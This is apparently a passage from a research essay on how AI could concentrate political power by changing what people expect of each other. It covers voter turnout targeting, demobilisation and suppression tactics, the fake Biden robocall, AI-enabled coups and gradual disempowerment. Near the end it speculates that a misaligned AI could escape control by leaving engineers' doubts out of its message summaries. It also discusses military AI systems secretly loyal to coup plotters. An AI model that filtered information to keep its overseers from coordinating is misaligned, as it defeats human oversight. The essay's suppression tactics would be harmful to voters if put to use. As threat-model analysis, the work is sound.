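How strongly people would respond depends on whether they treat the assistant more like a stranger or a friend. Texts from strangers raised turnout by 0.25 points in the 2018 experiment. During the same election, an app called Outvote let people message their own friends, and *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects...* estimated an effect of 8.3 points on the friends they reached, though the true figure could be as low as 1.2. If an assistant reminded 1.1 million users, the first estimate would mean 2,750 extra votes and the second about 91,000. A friend may ask later whether you voted, and most people would not mind admitting to an app that they hadn't, though somebody who talks to an AI companion every evening might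 mind more. In the basic income experiment, users who trusted the service seemed to move further than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A company could use this to help one side by choosing whom to remind. Years of conversations would give it a good idea of each user's politics. If it reminded only the users who leaned its way, the other side's supporters would hear nothing, and the recipients would have no reason to complain because every message would be accurate and polite.

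### Gaining power while opinion stays still

Suppose 100,000 people can vote in a party primary, of whom 52,000 prefer candidate A and 48,000 prefer B. If 20 per cent of each group votes, A wins by 10,400 to 9,600. B can win without changing anyone's mind if turnout among B's supporters rises to 21.7 per cent, which is about 800 more votes. A pollster who asked all 100,000 people would find A ahead by four points both before and after the rise in turnout.

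Based on the estimates for low-profile elections, texting all of B's supporters would bring about 280 extra votes, canvassing them about 660, and sending them mail that applies social pressure nearly 1,200. If an AI conversation worked as well as a canvasser's visit, B would need conversations with about 17,500 supporters to win, which is more than a third of them. A texting campaign with a 1 per cent reply rate would lead to only 480 conversations and 22 extra votes. An assistant that a third of B's supporters already used could bring B close to winning.

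B also has to know who these supporters are, since turning out everyone equally would only help A. The texting systems may be worth more than their direct effect suggests. NPR reports that they record what each voter wants from a politician and that campaigns use these records to shape later messages. A campaign could also use them to decide whom to remind to vote on election day.

The margin in American primaries and municipal elections is often below 500 votes, according to *Why Voter Mobilization Matters* (Green and Gerber, 2019). The people who vote can also differ a good deal from the public. In Wisconsin in 2022, 2023 and 2025, they were much more Democratic than the state as a whole, according to Split Ticket (2025), an election analysis site.

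Fundraising depends even less on average opinion, because a candidate whom most people dislike can still be funded by a devoted minority, and donors don't have to live in the district. AI is already good at asking for donations, and raised over three times as much as professional canvassers when Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two. A campaign can also spend what it raises on reaching more people, which eases the bottleneck.

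Harassment needs the fewest people to have an effect. If a campaign held 10,000 conversations with angry supporters and one in fifty then sent an abusive message to the same election official, she would receive 200 of them. That rate is invented, and signing a petition about pigs is very different from threatening someone, so we can't tell from the experiments whether AI could produce it. But if the messages made her resign, 200 people would have forced her out, whatever the rest of the public thought of her. Both parties' efforts to turn out voters partly cancel out, but if both sides harass officials, more officials resign.

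## Keeping opponents from acting

In the primary example from the previous section, candidate B needed about 800 extra votes to win. B could also win by keeping just over 800 of A's supporters at home, which would cut their turnout from 20 per cent to just under 18.5. This is demobilisation, which keeps opponents from acting without having to win them over. Hard propaganda can do this by making a government look too strong to challenge. Opponents may also stay at home because they never heard about a protest, have the wrong date for an election, or doubt the evidence of a scandal.

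### Changing the subject

In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. The Chinese government was long rumoured to pay people half a yuan per comment to post in its favour, and most journalists and academics thought these people argued with the government's critics. The leaked emails provided the first reliable collection of the comments, because the people who wrote them had sent copies to the office to show that they had done their work.

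King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. Almost all came from government offices, including the tax bureau and the district court, and they found no sign that anyone was paid per post. In a random sample of 200, none argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. About 80 per cent of all the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs.

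To find out whether other places did the same, the researchers took a random sample of 100 counties and looked for accounts with no more than ten followers that had responded to the county government's page on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. These accounts also posted mostly cheerleading. The researchers then messaged suspected propagandists and asked, in flattering terms, whether they had experience guiding public opinion. Of those who replied, 59 per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent of known propagandists from the leak and 19 per cent of other users.

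The posts came in bursts, often when officials feared unrest. After riots in distant Xinjiang in 2013, the Zhanggong office circulated three popular posts about them at 5.30 pm. By 8 pm it was reporting hundreds of new posts. These covered subjects such as local economic development, since arguing about the riots would have kept people talking about them.

People can't decide to join a protest they never hear about. Those who hear about it but see nobody else discussing it will expect a smaller crowd, which lowers p, the estimated chance of success. Suppose one post in ten in a local feed is about a planned protest. Someone who reads 20 posts at random has a 12 per cent chance of missing the news, and two friends who each do so have a 77 per cent chance of both seeing it. If filler posts reduce the share to one in a hundred, the chance of missing the news rises to 82 per cent, and the chance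 that both friends see it falls to 3 per cent. Real feeds favour posts from friends and popular posts, so filler would probably work less well than this.

King and colleagues' estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year is rough. They calculated that Zhanggong produced 0.53 posts per internet user, then raised the rate to 0.73 by using two different counts of internet users in the surrounding province. Applying the 0.53 rate to the whole country gives about 330 million posts.

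The researchers looked for signs of automation and concluded that people had written every post. A language model could do most of that work, start within seconds of a riot, and reply to comments so that the diversion looked like a real conversation. It could also work in languages that local officials don't speak. But people may scroll past cheerleading written by AI as easily as cheerleading written by humans. King and colleagues could not measure how distracting the posts were, so we don't know whether the posts kept anyone from protesting.

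Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, calls this method flooding. In The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), an interview about her book on Chinese censorship, she distinguishes it from fear and friction. Fear raises k by threatening people with punishment. Friction raises c, the effort of acting, by making information harder to reach, for instance by slowing websites or rearranging search results. Because most internet users are impatient, a small delay can greatly affect what they read. A state-approved chatbot could also add friction by answering questions about a banned protest so vaguely that users give up.

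Flooding is easier for a democracy's opponents to use than fear or friction, because laws protecting free speech limit those two. Roberts said in 2018 that flooding could affect what Americans read and shared, but that researchers still disagreed about whether it had affected turnout or how people voted.

### A fake call from the president

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a call in which a voice like Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) shows how little work this took. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8.57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10.13. The recording cost $150. Kramer gave a calling company a list of likely Democratic voters, and the company had placed 9,581 calls by 7.12 on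 Sunday evening. He also had the calls display the phone number of a former state party chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden.

The message said that voting on Tuesday would make no difference, which would lower p. Prosecutors alleged that it also implied that anyone who voted in the primary could not vote in November. For a voter who believed this, c would rise, because voting on Tuesday would mean giving up a more important vote.

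Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate. In November 2025, a federal judge ruled against him by default because he had failed to appear, ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters, and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Kramer says he will not pay the voters or a $6 million penalty from the FCC (Insurance Journal, 2025). Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

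The FCC penalised Kramer for displaying a false phone number with intent to cause harm. It did not have to prove that anyone had stayed at home, and we don't know how many people did. Investigators identified him through the records of American phone companies. An operator abroad might be much harder to find or punish.

### Small obstacles to voting

It may not take much to stop someone from voting. Barton (2012), in *Keeping Out the Vote*, uses a standard rule for voting that closely resembles the decision rule here. With a secret ballot, k drops out and a person votes if

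p·g + s > c

In this version, p is the chance that one person's vote will decide the election. That chance is tiny, so the decision to vote depends mostly on whether s, the satisfaction or social reward of voting, exceeds c. Someone for whom s is 1.2 and c is 1 will vote, but they will stay home if extra effort or confusion raises c by 0.3.

Efforts to keep particular voters at home are much older than AI. Barton describes several, and *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) adds more recent ones.

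| Where and when | Message | Main term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in Michigan, 2004 | Post your absentee ballot to this address (the wrong one) | c, the effort of casting a vote that counts |
| Flyers in Philadelphia, 2008 | Police will arrest voters who have outstanding traffic warrants | c, because the arrest would come whoever won |
| Calls in Maryland, 2010 | The Democrats have already succeeded, so watch the results on TV | p, the chance that another vote matters |
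| Russian advertisements on Facebook, 2016 | Nobody represents black people, so boycott the election | g and s, the value of winning and the reward for voting |
| Calls in battleground states, 2020 | Stay safe, stay home | c, the apparent danger of going out |

The Facebook message is partly ordinary persuasion, since it attacks the candidates. The others could work on someone whose political views never change.

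### Do these campaigns reduce turnout?

Researchers can't ethically trick people out of a real vote. Barton first tried to run an experiment in a student government election, but the university refused to let anyone "tamper" with it. He then held a mock election on a campus during Virginia's 2009 election for governor, with a $1,000 lottery to encourage turnout. About 12 per cent of the control group voted, compared with 6 per cent of students who received an official-looking message with false information about when to vote. With only 380 people in the experiment, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Students on politics-related courses seemed unaffected, and those who had received a warning about false messages voted at about the same rate as the control group.

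Before Canada's 2011 federal election, callers allegedly asked people whether they supported the Conservative candidate. Those who said no then got a second call, supposedly from the election authority, directing them to the wrong polling station. Cornwall and Kessler (2012), in *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?*, compared polling stations within each district. Turnout had fallen at stations where most voters opposed the Conservatives, and in the 27 districts that first reported such calls, it had fallen further by about 3 percentage points, or 2,500 votes per district.

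The list of districts later grew to 77, and with the longer lists the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cornwall and Kessler think the early list is more reliable because it seems to have come from inside the election authority, while later complaints followed heavy news coverage. That is reasonable, but the result is still weak evidence because it depends on which list researchers use.

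Kim and colleagues had better data on who saw the messages. For six weeks before the 2016 American election, volunteers ran software that recorded every advertisement they saw online. The researchers matched these volunteers to official voting records. People who had seen suppression advertisements were 1.86 percentage points less likely to vote than people who had not, after the researchers statistically balanced the two groups on 35 characteristics.

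However, advertisers chose whom to target rather than assigning the advertisements at random, and they may have chosen people who were already wavering for reasons that the 35 characteristics did not capture. The researchers also counted promotion of third-party candidates and attacks on a voter's own side as suppression, so the result covers more than calls to stay at home. In a press brief, Kim and colleagues put the loss at 4.7 million votes. That figure is probably much too high, because it seems to apply the effect to every adult in the country, including those who never saw an advertisement.

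None of these campaigns used AI, but AI could make each step cheaper. In one conversation, an AI caller could find out whom a voter supports, switch to the voter's first language and give the wrong polling station. If the voter said an official letter gave a different address, the caller could invent an explanation, which a prerecorded message cannot do. But each call could also leave a witness or a recording, so larger campaigns are more likely to attract attention before polling day.

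### Wrong answers that nobody intended

Chatbots can also give voters the wrong date by mistake. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the American midterms. In October 2026, 13.9 per cent of their answers to practical questions about voting were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained a mistake that could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

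Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the test, said it got similar results on Claude's website.

If a million people each asked one such question, a rate of 5.9 per cent would produce 59,000 potentially misleading answers, about six times the number of fake Biden calls. An error prevents a vote only if someone relies on it, and many people will check the date or already know it. The test measured the answers, not what voters did with them. Accidental errors also affect supporters of both parties, so they may not change who wins unless one side uses the less accurate chatbots more. A company could deliberately mislead one side with errors that looked just like these.

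### Making real evidence look fake

A politician facing a true accusation can say that the evidence is fake, and the benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether this benefit exists in five survey experiments, which showed more than 15,000 Americans stories about political scandals and varied how the politician responded. The politician might suggest that nobody can tell what is true any more, or rally supporters against the opponents who had supposedly made the story up.

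According to Williamson's summary in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, false denials of this kind preserved more support for politicians than apologising or staying silent, and they worked on voters of different parties. They worked less well when there was video evidence. In another experiment, a fact-check could remove the benefit.

AI makes false denials more believable, because people know that software can now imitate a voice or a face. It hardly makes them easier to write, since a denial takes only one sentence. Video evidence may be less effective against false denials now than it was in these experiments, which the researchers ran before convincing AI video became common.

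The experiments measured support for the politician, so they don't show whether a denial keeps opponents from acting. A denial that makes people doubt the scandal is ordinary persuasion, and it may lower g by making them care less about removing the politician. But a denial could also deter people who are certain the evidence is real. If they think their neighbours will dismiss it, they will expect fewer people at a protest, and p will fall.

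It is even less clear whether general distrust makes people withdraw from politics. Someone who thinks every source lies may decide that finding out the truth isn't worth the effort, and that no evidence will bring a politician down. But distrust can also lead to action. The people who stormed the Capitol because they rejected the 2020 election result distrusted officials and journalists but trusted Trump. Perhaps people withdraw when they trust nobody and act when they distrust one side but trust the other. The liar's dividend experiments were not designed to test this.

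### Fear of posting

Criticising a government online takes almost no effort, so a government that wants to prevent it has to make it feel dangerous. Russia punishes some critical posts but not many others, and it is hard to predict which. For *Signaling silence*, Dal, Nisbet and Kamenchuk (2022) surveyed 951 Russians in April 2018. Each read an invented news story about activists who had protested against corruption on social media. The government punished the activists severely in one version but not in the other. Participants then said how they felt about posting on the subject, how likely they thought punishment was, and whether they intended to post.

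The harsher story made people more afraid, more inclined to expect punishment, and less proud, confident or enthusiastic about posting, though all these effects were small. People who felt more of those positive emotions were more willing to post, but expecting punishment had no clear relationship with people's intentions. Fear was linked to silence only among people who cared most about corruption, who would otherwise have been the most likely to speak.

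In the decision rule, stories about punishment may therefore work partly by lowering s, the satisfaction of speaking out, as well as by raising k. The risk of prison is also low, which suggests people are not just calculating the odds. According to Freedom House, a non-governmental organisation cited by Dal and colleagues, Russia was by 2019 imprisoning one person every eight days for online activity, or about 46 a year in a country of more than 140 million.

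By reducing positive feelings, the harsher story lowered intentions by only about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The real effect may be larger, because one short article can't reproduce years of such news, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone posted.

Roberts argues that governments mostly use fear against journalists and other influential people, because it is hard to threaten the whole population credibly. AI could change this, because a language model can read every public post, pick out the critical ones and send each writer a personal warning within minutes. Some warnings would go to people who had written nothing critical, but this might suit the government, since people who can't tell which posts are safe may stop posting about politics.

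### Taunting protesters

Governments sometimes insult protesters when we might expect them to try to calm them. In *Propaganda as Provocation*, a doctoral thesis on the 2019–20 protests in Hong Kong, Yeung (2025) argues that this can be deliberate. Taunts enrage protesters and push some of them towards more radical methods, which discourage the rest of the public from joining. The government can then repress the movement with less political backlash.

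Under the decision rule, a movement could become angrier and smaller at the same time. A moderate with the starting values from the first section joins with a margin of 1. If other protesters turn violent and the moderate's friends start to disapprove of the movement, s might fall from 0 to −1.5, and the moderate would stay home. For a radical whose friends admire confrontation, s would rise instead.

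Yeung found in an experiment that taunts radicalised people, but had only limited success in intimidating them or rallying the government's supporters. A separate survey linked radicalisation to lower support for the movement and greater acceptance of repression. The argument depends on combining these two findings. However, a person who stops supporting a movement in a survey may never have intended to march. Protesters may also have turned to radical methods for other reasons, such as the conduct of the police.

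AI would let a government reply to thousands of protesters' posts with insults based on what each person had written before. The government could also use AI to run accounts that pose as protesters and call for violence, so that the public blames the movement for things its members never said. Yeung's evidence is about older kinds of propaganda, and we don't know whether personal insults would make people more radical or just make them block the sender.

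### When pressure rouses people

Threats and lies can also lead people to act. When China blocked Instagram, many people got around the country's internet controls for the first time. According to Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, these new users soon moved on from pictures of pop stars to banned political material. South China Morning Post's *Censorship in China*, a review of Roberts's book, adds that people whose posts are censored become more likely to keep posting on the same subject. Trump's shows of force in 2020 also made his opponents more willing to protest, as an earlier section described.

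Like hard propaganda, a threat backfires if the anger it causes outweighs the fear. In the standard example (p = 0.6), a threat that raises k from 10 to 13 lowers the balance in favour of protesting by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If the threat also angers people enough to raise s by more than 1.2, more of them will protest. A threat is more likely to backfire when people think the protest will succeed, because they then expect to escape punishment.

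This objection is strongest against methods that people can see, such as threats and blocked websites. It is much weaker against flooding, because people don't resent a distraction they haven't noticed. A voter who believes a false election date has no reason to be angry until the polls have closed. Provocation depends on making a few people angry, and the government gains if their anger keeps many more at home.

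Exposing a false message before the vote can therefore make a large difference. The White House said the Biden call was fake the day after it went out, which left voters a day to hear the news before the primary. Barton's experiment suggests that warning voters in advance could protect them even better. But if officials only tell people to beware of false messages, some may start to doubt genuine reminders too, so the warning should also give the correct date and tell voters where to check their polling place.

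## Who would gain power, and how much

A ruler needs a fairly small number of people to carry out orders and a much larger number not to interfere. Neither group has to think the ruler deserves power. A colonel may obey because he expects the other colonels to obey, and a clerk who hates the government may stay at her desk because she expects no one else to protest.

Most accounts of how AI could concentrate power describe machines taking over work that people used to do, such as fighting, planning and running offices. The forms of influence in the earlier sections explain why the people a ruler still needs might help, or stand aside, without changing their minds.

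### Coups as a guessing game among officers

The political scientist Naunihal Singh applied this reasoning to military coups in *Seizing Power* (2014), which covers attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. Singh thinks each officer tries to join whichever side the others will join, so plotters succeed by convincing officers that nearly the whole army already supports them. He calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Good Authority's review, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, says he rejects the views that the side with more firepower wins, as in a battle, and that the more popular side wins, as in an election.

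The Good Authority reviewer once predicted that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that most citizens strongly rejected military rule. After Singh replied with counterexamples such as Mali, the reviewer conceded that these surveys do not show whether people will support a coup when one happens.

In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explained why coup plotters often seize radio stations. A broadcast creates common knowledge, because each officer who hears it knows that the others are hearing it too. Officers who see a tweet can't tell how many colleagues have seen it, and following an opposition leader's account might look like treason. Posts from a swarm of AI accounts would have the same weakness. Singh also thought that the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó had weakened his appeal to the army in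 2019 by appearing with low-ranking soldiers instead of a senior officer.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) presents a model of coups that can be fitted to data. It uses the decision rule from the first section, but leaves out effort and the social reward. The coup succeeds if the share of people who join is at least θ, the regime's strength. A regime with θ at or below 0 falls even if nobody joins, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. People's expectations of each other can decide the outcome only when θ is between those limits.

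The theory has had mixed success. Baker and colleagues note that laboratory tests have given this kind of model only limited support, and that people often seem to think just a few steps ahead about what others will do. They also note that coup attempts have become rarer while the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) suggests that the success rate is about half because plotters wait until their chances justify the risk. If so, AI that helped plotters coordinate might lead to more attempts without making each one more likely to succeed.

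### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. In a podcast interview about their argument, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on the office, as in Venezuela. AI could give such a leader an advantage in political manoeuvring if the leader controlled the most powerful AI and could keep rivals from using anything similar. It could also replace officials and soldiers who might refuse to cooperate.

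Until it does, the leader has to deal with people who could stop the coup by acting together. A judge or agency head who resists alone will probably lose the job without stopping the coup, so each needs to know whether others will resist. Fake public support for the leader could make resistance look hopeless. Real supporters could show their loyalty by harassing the first official who objected, which would warn the rest.

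Soldiers face the same problem. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can win even if most of the other soldiers prefer the existing government, as long as those soldiers don't know how many others agree with them. He thinks a coup could also succeed if 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The plotters would only have to demobilise most of the army, meaning keep it inactive. Ordinary citizens usually act last, and a show of strength may keep them at home once the army seems united.

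Good Authority's *Tweeting Turkey* points out that coups have to start with few people, because the government will probably discover a plot that too many know about. AI could reduce the number further by doing work that once required trusted assistants, such as studying which officers might waver. But plotters still have to announce the coup publicly and be believed, which favours people who already have authority. According to Australian Outlook, Singh found that plotters' rank was closely related to their success.

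### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process, which nobody has to plan, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their work. Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. States funded mainly by oil can already be less responsive to their citizens, and a state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might be similar. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) examines the possibility that officials keep their formal authority while machines determine which options they have.

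People could slow this process by coordinating. Workers could strike before AI made strikes harmless, officials could insist on reviewing important decisions, and citizens could protest. But an agency that keeps human reviewers looks slow and expensive if all the others have automated. Each director may automate because they expect the others to, even if they would all prefer that no agency did. A company selling the software could encourage this just by convincing each director that the rest had already decided to automate.

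A gradual change also gives people no obvious moment to act. A stolen election can lead people to protest on the same day, but an office that replaces a tenth of its clerks each year may never provoke a protest. Hadshar, whose views Qureshi summarises, thinks that AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree without a coup. She doubts that checks and balances that developed at human speed will work at AI speed. If decisions take minutes, opponents may not find out in time what other opponents plan to do.

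Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He argues that their account includes feedback that worsens the problem but omits feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and conflict. This is a fair criticism of a forecast that disempowerment will happen, but it does not show that opponents would win. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may make it harder for people to coordinate, which is a reason to doubt that opponents would succeed.

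### A seizure of power in which nobody changes their mind

Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the army to seize the ballot boxes. Of the army's 100 commanders, 10 are part of the plot, 20 will refuse whatever the others do, and 70 want to refuse but are afraid of failing. These 70 follow the decision rule with its usual values (g = 10, k = 10, c = 1, s = 0), so they refuse only if they think the chance of stopping the president is above 55 per cent. For simplicity, suppose this chance equals the share of commanders who refuse. The numbers are all invented.

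If the 70 commanders expect each other to refuse, 90 refuse in total. If they expect each other to obey, only 20 refuse. In both cases their expectation proves correct. The president has to move them from expecting refusal to expecting obedience.

| Time | What happens | Refusals that a wavering commander expects | Balance in favour of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 pm | Commanders assume that their colleagues will follow the law | 90 | 7 |
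| Midnight | The president announces on every channel that the army supports him, with four generals beside him | 75 | 4 |
| 12.30 am | Commanders receive calls in which AI imitates colleagues and says that they will obey | 60 | 1 |
| 1 am | The phone network fails, and nobody has objected in public | 45 | −2 |
| 3 am | The 70 have obeyed, and everyone can see it | 20 | −7 |

At 3 am, 90 of the 100 commanders still oppose the president, and public opinion hasn't changed since the day before. To get this result by persuasion at 11 pm, the president would have had to reduce how much the 70 valued stopping him, from 10 to below 2.2.

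Coup plotters were bluffing long before AI. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a common tactic in which plotters gather the senior officers, announce that everyone in the room has agreed to a coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. AI could let them try the same bluff on officers who are far apart, by holding a hundred convincing conversations at once.

The calls don't have to fool everyone. If 35 of the 70 believe them and obey, at most 55 commanders can refuse, and the balance for the other 35 falls to zero. If those 35 realise this, they will obey too, even if they know the calls were fake.

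The president's opponents can use the same process. If one of the 20 determined commanders appeared live on television at 12.45 with a dozen others, the expected number of refusals might return to 75, and the coup would fail.

Street protests could also help, though not always the side the protesters support. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* models protests as a public signal that helps the elite coordinate a coup. In the model, the elite react too strongly to the signal because everyone else can see it too. By that reasoning, a president has a second motive for keeping protesters at home, since without protests, officers with doubts don't learn how many people share them.

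Real commanders would be harder to fool than those in the example. They could agree on code words in advance, or drive to the next base and ask, but the deception would only have to last a few hours.

### Who gains from each kind of influence

The table compares the kinds of influence, with persuasion included for reference. The entries on who gains are judgements, because no study has measured how much power anyone would gain. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

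| Kind of influence | What it changes | Who gains most | Does it need secrecy? | How AI changes the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show of strength | Estimated chance of success (p) and fear of punishment (k) | Incumbents | No, people have to see it | Images get cheaper, but troops and airtime do not | Moderate: surveys in several countries found less willingness to protest, but the effect vanished or reversed in others |
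| Changing expectations | What people think others will do, and so p | Incumbents, coup plotters, foreign governments, possibly a misaligned AI | Yes, if the supporters are fake | Fake supporters get much cheaper, but credible broadcasts do not | Strong theory, mixed field results, and no measured effect of AI on political expectations |
| Identity expression | Social reward (s) | Leaders with devoted followers, including challengers | No | Material gets cheaper, but sharing it still risks a person's reputation | Good on why people share, almost none on power |
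| Mobilisation | Effort (c) and s | Organised groups, and companies with many users | Only if the operator hides whom it leaves out | Conversations get much cheaper, but reaching people does not | Strong for petitions, little on AI and turnout |
| Demobilisation | c, k and p | Incumbents and foreign governments, possibly a misaligned AI | Yes for distraction and false instructions, no for threats | Much cheaper, though accurate threats need data | Weak: uncertain effects on turnout, and almost nothing on protest |
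| Persuasion | Value of the cause (g) | Anyone who can hold people's attention | Sometimes | Much cheaper | Strong in experiments, but weak for hidden persuasion in daily use |

Incumbents have the most options because they already have the airtime, the police and the records. They may not need very good AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that support authoritarian practices in different kinds of regime, and found that the features that made this possible, such as merging large stores of data, did not depend on accurate or advanced technology. Challengers depend more on surprise and on supporters who will take risks without being paid. If a foreign government fakes a general's voice, it can't stop the real general from speaking out.

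A misaligned AI would have no army or popular following, and a show of strength would warn people to shut it down. It might do better by stopping people from acting together. Suppose ten engineers each suspect something is wrong with a system, but each expects the others to call the concern paranoid. An AI that handled their messages could preserve those expectations by leaving the doubts out of its summaries. It could also help an ambitious politician who would gain more from keeping it than from removing it. This is speculation, but it suggests that a system could escape control without convincing anyone that it should.

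### When rulers no longer need people

Influence may matter much less if machines can replace the people rulers now have to influence. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats automation as the main way AI could centralise power, because workers, soldiers and officials lose their leverage once nobody needs their work. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after people throughout society became dissatisfied with how it ran the country. With sufficiently powerful AI, such a government might have replaced the people who would not cooperate.

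The example with 100 commanders shows how automation reduces the need for deception. Suppose machines replace some of the 70 wavering commanders and either obey the president or do nothing.

| Commanders replaced | Most who could refuse | Others whom the president must fool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 35 |
| 20 | 70 | 15 |
| 35 | 55 | 0 |

After 35 replacements, even officers who trusted each other completely would not expect to win. In Baker and colleagues' terms, full automation could push θ above 1, so that no number of participants could bring down the regime. Governments have traditionally made coups harder by dividing armed power among rival bodies. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, dividing control of computing systems in the same way helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. An army, a police force and a court system that all depended on one AI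 supplier might not meet this condition.

If rulers reach that point, the automation argument holds, and they no longer need most of the influence described in the earlier sections to stay in power. But to get there, they need legislators to pay for the machines, engineers to build them, and officers to hand over their units. Davidson notes that current law might allow military robots programmed to follow the head of state's instructions. Changing it would take a coalition willing to act before the danger is obvious. Influence over what these people expect of each other might therefore matter most in the years before automation, and least afterwards.

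### AI for the opposition

Opponents of a government can use AI too. It can translate leaflets, plan transport, explain the law to someone under arrest, and answer thousands of supporters at once. The petition experiments suggest that it could also get sympathisers to act. If Kuran is right that some regimes survive because people hide their opposition, the opponents have the most to gain from better communication. Software could collect secret pledges to strike only if 10,000 others also pledge, then publish the total once it reaches that number, so nobody would have to go first.

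Saving people effort will probably not be enough where punishment is severe. If AI halves the effort required, c, in the standard example, the balance in favour of joining a protest rises by 0.5. The government can cancel this by lowering people's estimate of the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5 points if there were no punishment. The pledge system would help more because it changes expectations, but supporters would have to trust it, and an informer might learn their names or add thousands of fake pledges.

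Competition could also limit what any one group gains. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists as one argument against prioritising the problem that power may stay distributed by default. Davidson's worry about political manoeuvring depends on one side having much better AI than its opponents. If parties, courts, newspapers and unions all had similar systems, a leader would find it harder to outmanoeuvre them, although the software would not give them the same access to soldiers or police records.

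Jedlička argues that people may also resist powerful AI before it arrives, because they expect it to come. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Public alarm about AI could lead to strikes, bans or violence that forecasters would miss if they tracked only the technology's progress. He supports this with social theory and historical analogies, but measurements of how much AI helps real opposition movements seem to be missing.

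### Slow changes in belief

More than a billion people use AI, so lasting changes in belief might eventually matter more than everything else in this section. Expectations can reverse overnight, as in the army example, but a ruler most people sincerely admire doesn't have to keep frightening or distracting them. People who come to share a company's view of the world might also never see a reason to organise against it.

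The size of the gain depends mainly on whether small effects accumulate. In the eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion, the shift was equivalent to about 1 percentage point of the vote. If every eight weeks added another point and nothing faded, the total after five years would be about 32 points. If only 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survived each eight weeks, roughly the share that remained after a month in the 2025 persuasion experiments, the total would never reach 2 points.

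The available evidence favours the lower figure, because the effect did not grow during the eight weeks. But the participants were adults with existing views who could use other sources of information, and the hidden persuasion lasted less than two months. We can't infer much from the experiment about an eight-year-old who learns history from an assistant. The experiment also did not measure whether the chatbot changed what users thought other people believed.

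### Comparisons that the evidence cannot settle

Most measured effects of the alternatives to persuasion are also small. Government videos lowered stated willingness to protest by six or seven percentage points in two countries, and text messages from strangers raised voter turnout by a quarter of a point. A fall of seven points among 10,000 potential protesters would keep 700 at home, if people acted on their survey answers. Whether that saves a government depends on whether the other 9,300 still think enough people will protest.

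A small push near a tipping point can have a large effect, but an operator who doesn't know the protesters' thresholds can't predict whether it will end the protest, change nothing or provoke a larger one. In Hong Kong, students who learned that more of their classmates planned to march became less likely to go. A government that misjudged such a reaction could strengthen the movement it wanted to stop.

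We can't yet say whether AI gains more power by changing attitudes or by changing expectations, because the experiments measured different things that can't be compared directly. The persuasion experiments mostly measured agreement, the propaganda experiments mostly measured stated willingness to protest, and the petition experiments measured signatures. A fair comparison would give one group an argument for a cause, a similar group accurate news about how many others support it, and a third similar group practical help with taking part. It would then record what each group did in a setting where taking part was safe.

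It is also unclear whether AI helps incumbents more than their opponents. Researchers have tested government propaganda much more often than AI tools for opposition groups, so the longer list of advantages for incumbents may partly reflect what they chose to study. Singh's evidence on coups ends in 2000, before officers had reason to doubt a colleague's voice on the phone. Fake calls might fool officers, or might make them ignore every message until they could meet in person, which would slow both plotters and defenders.

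## What current tests and safety rules measure

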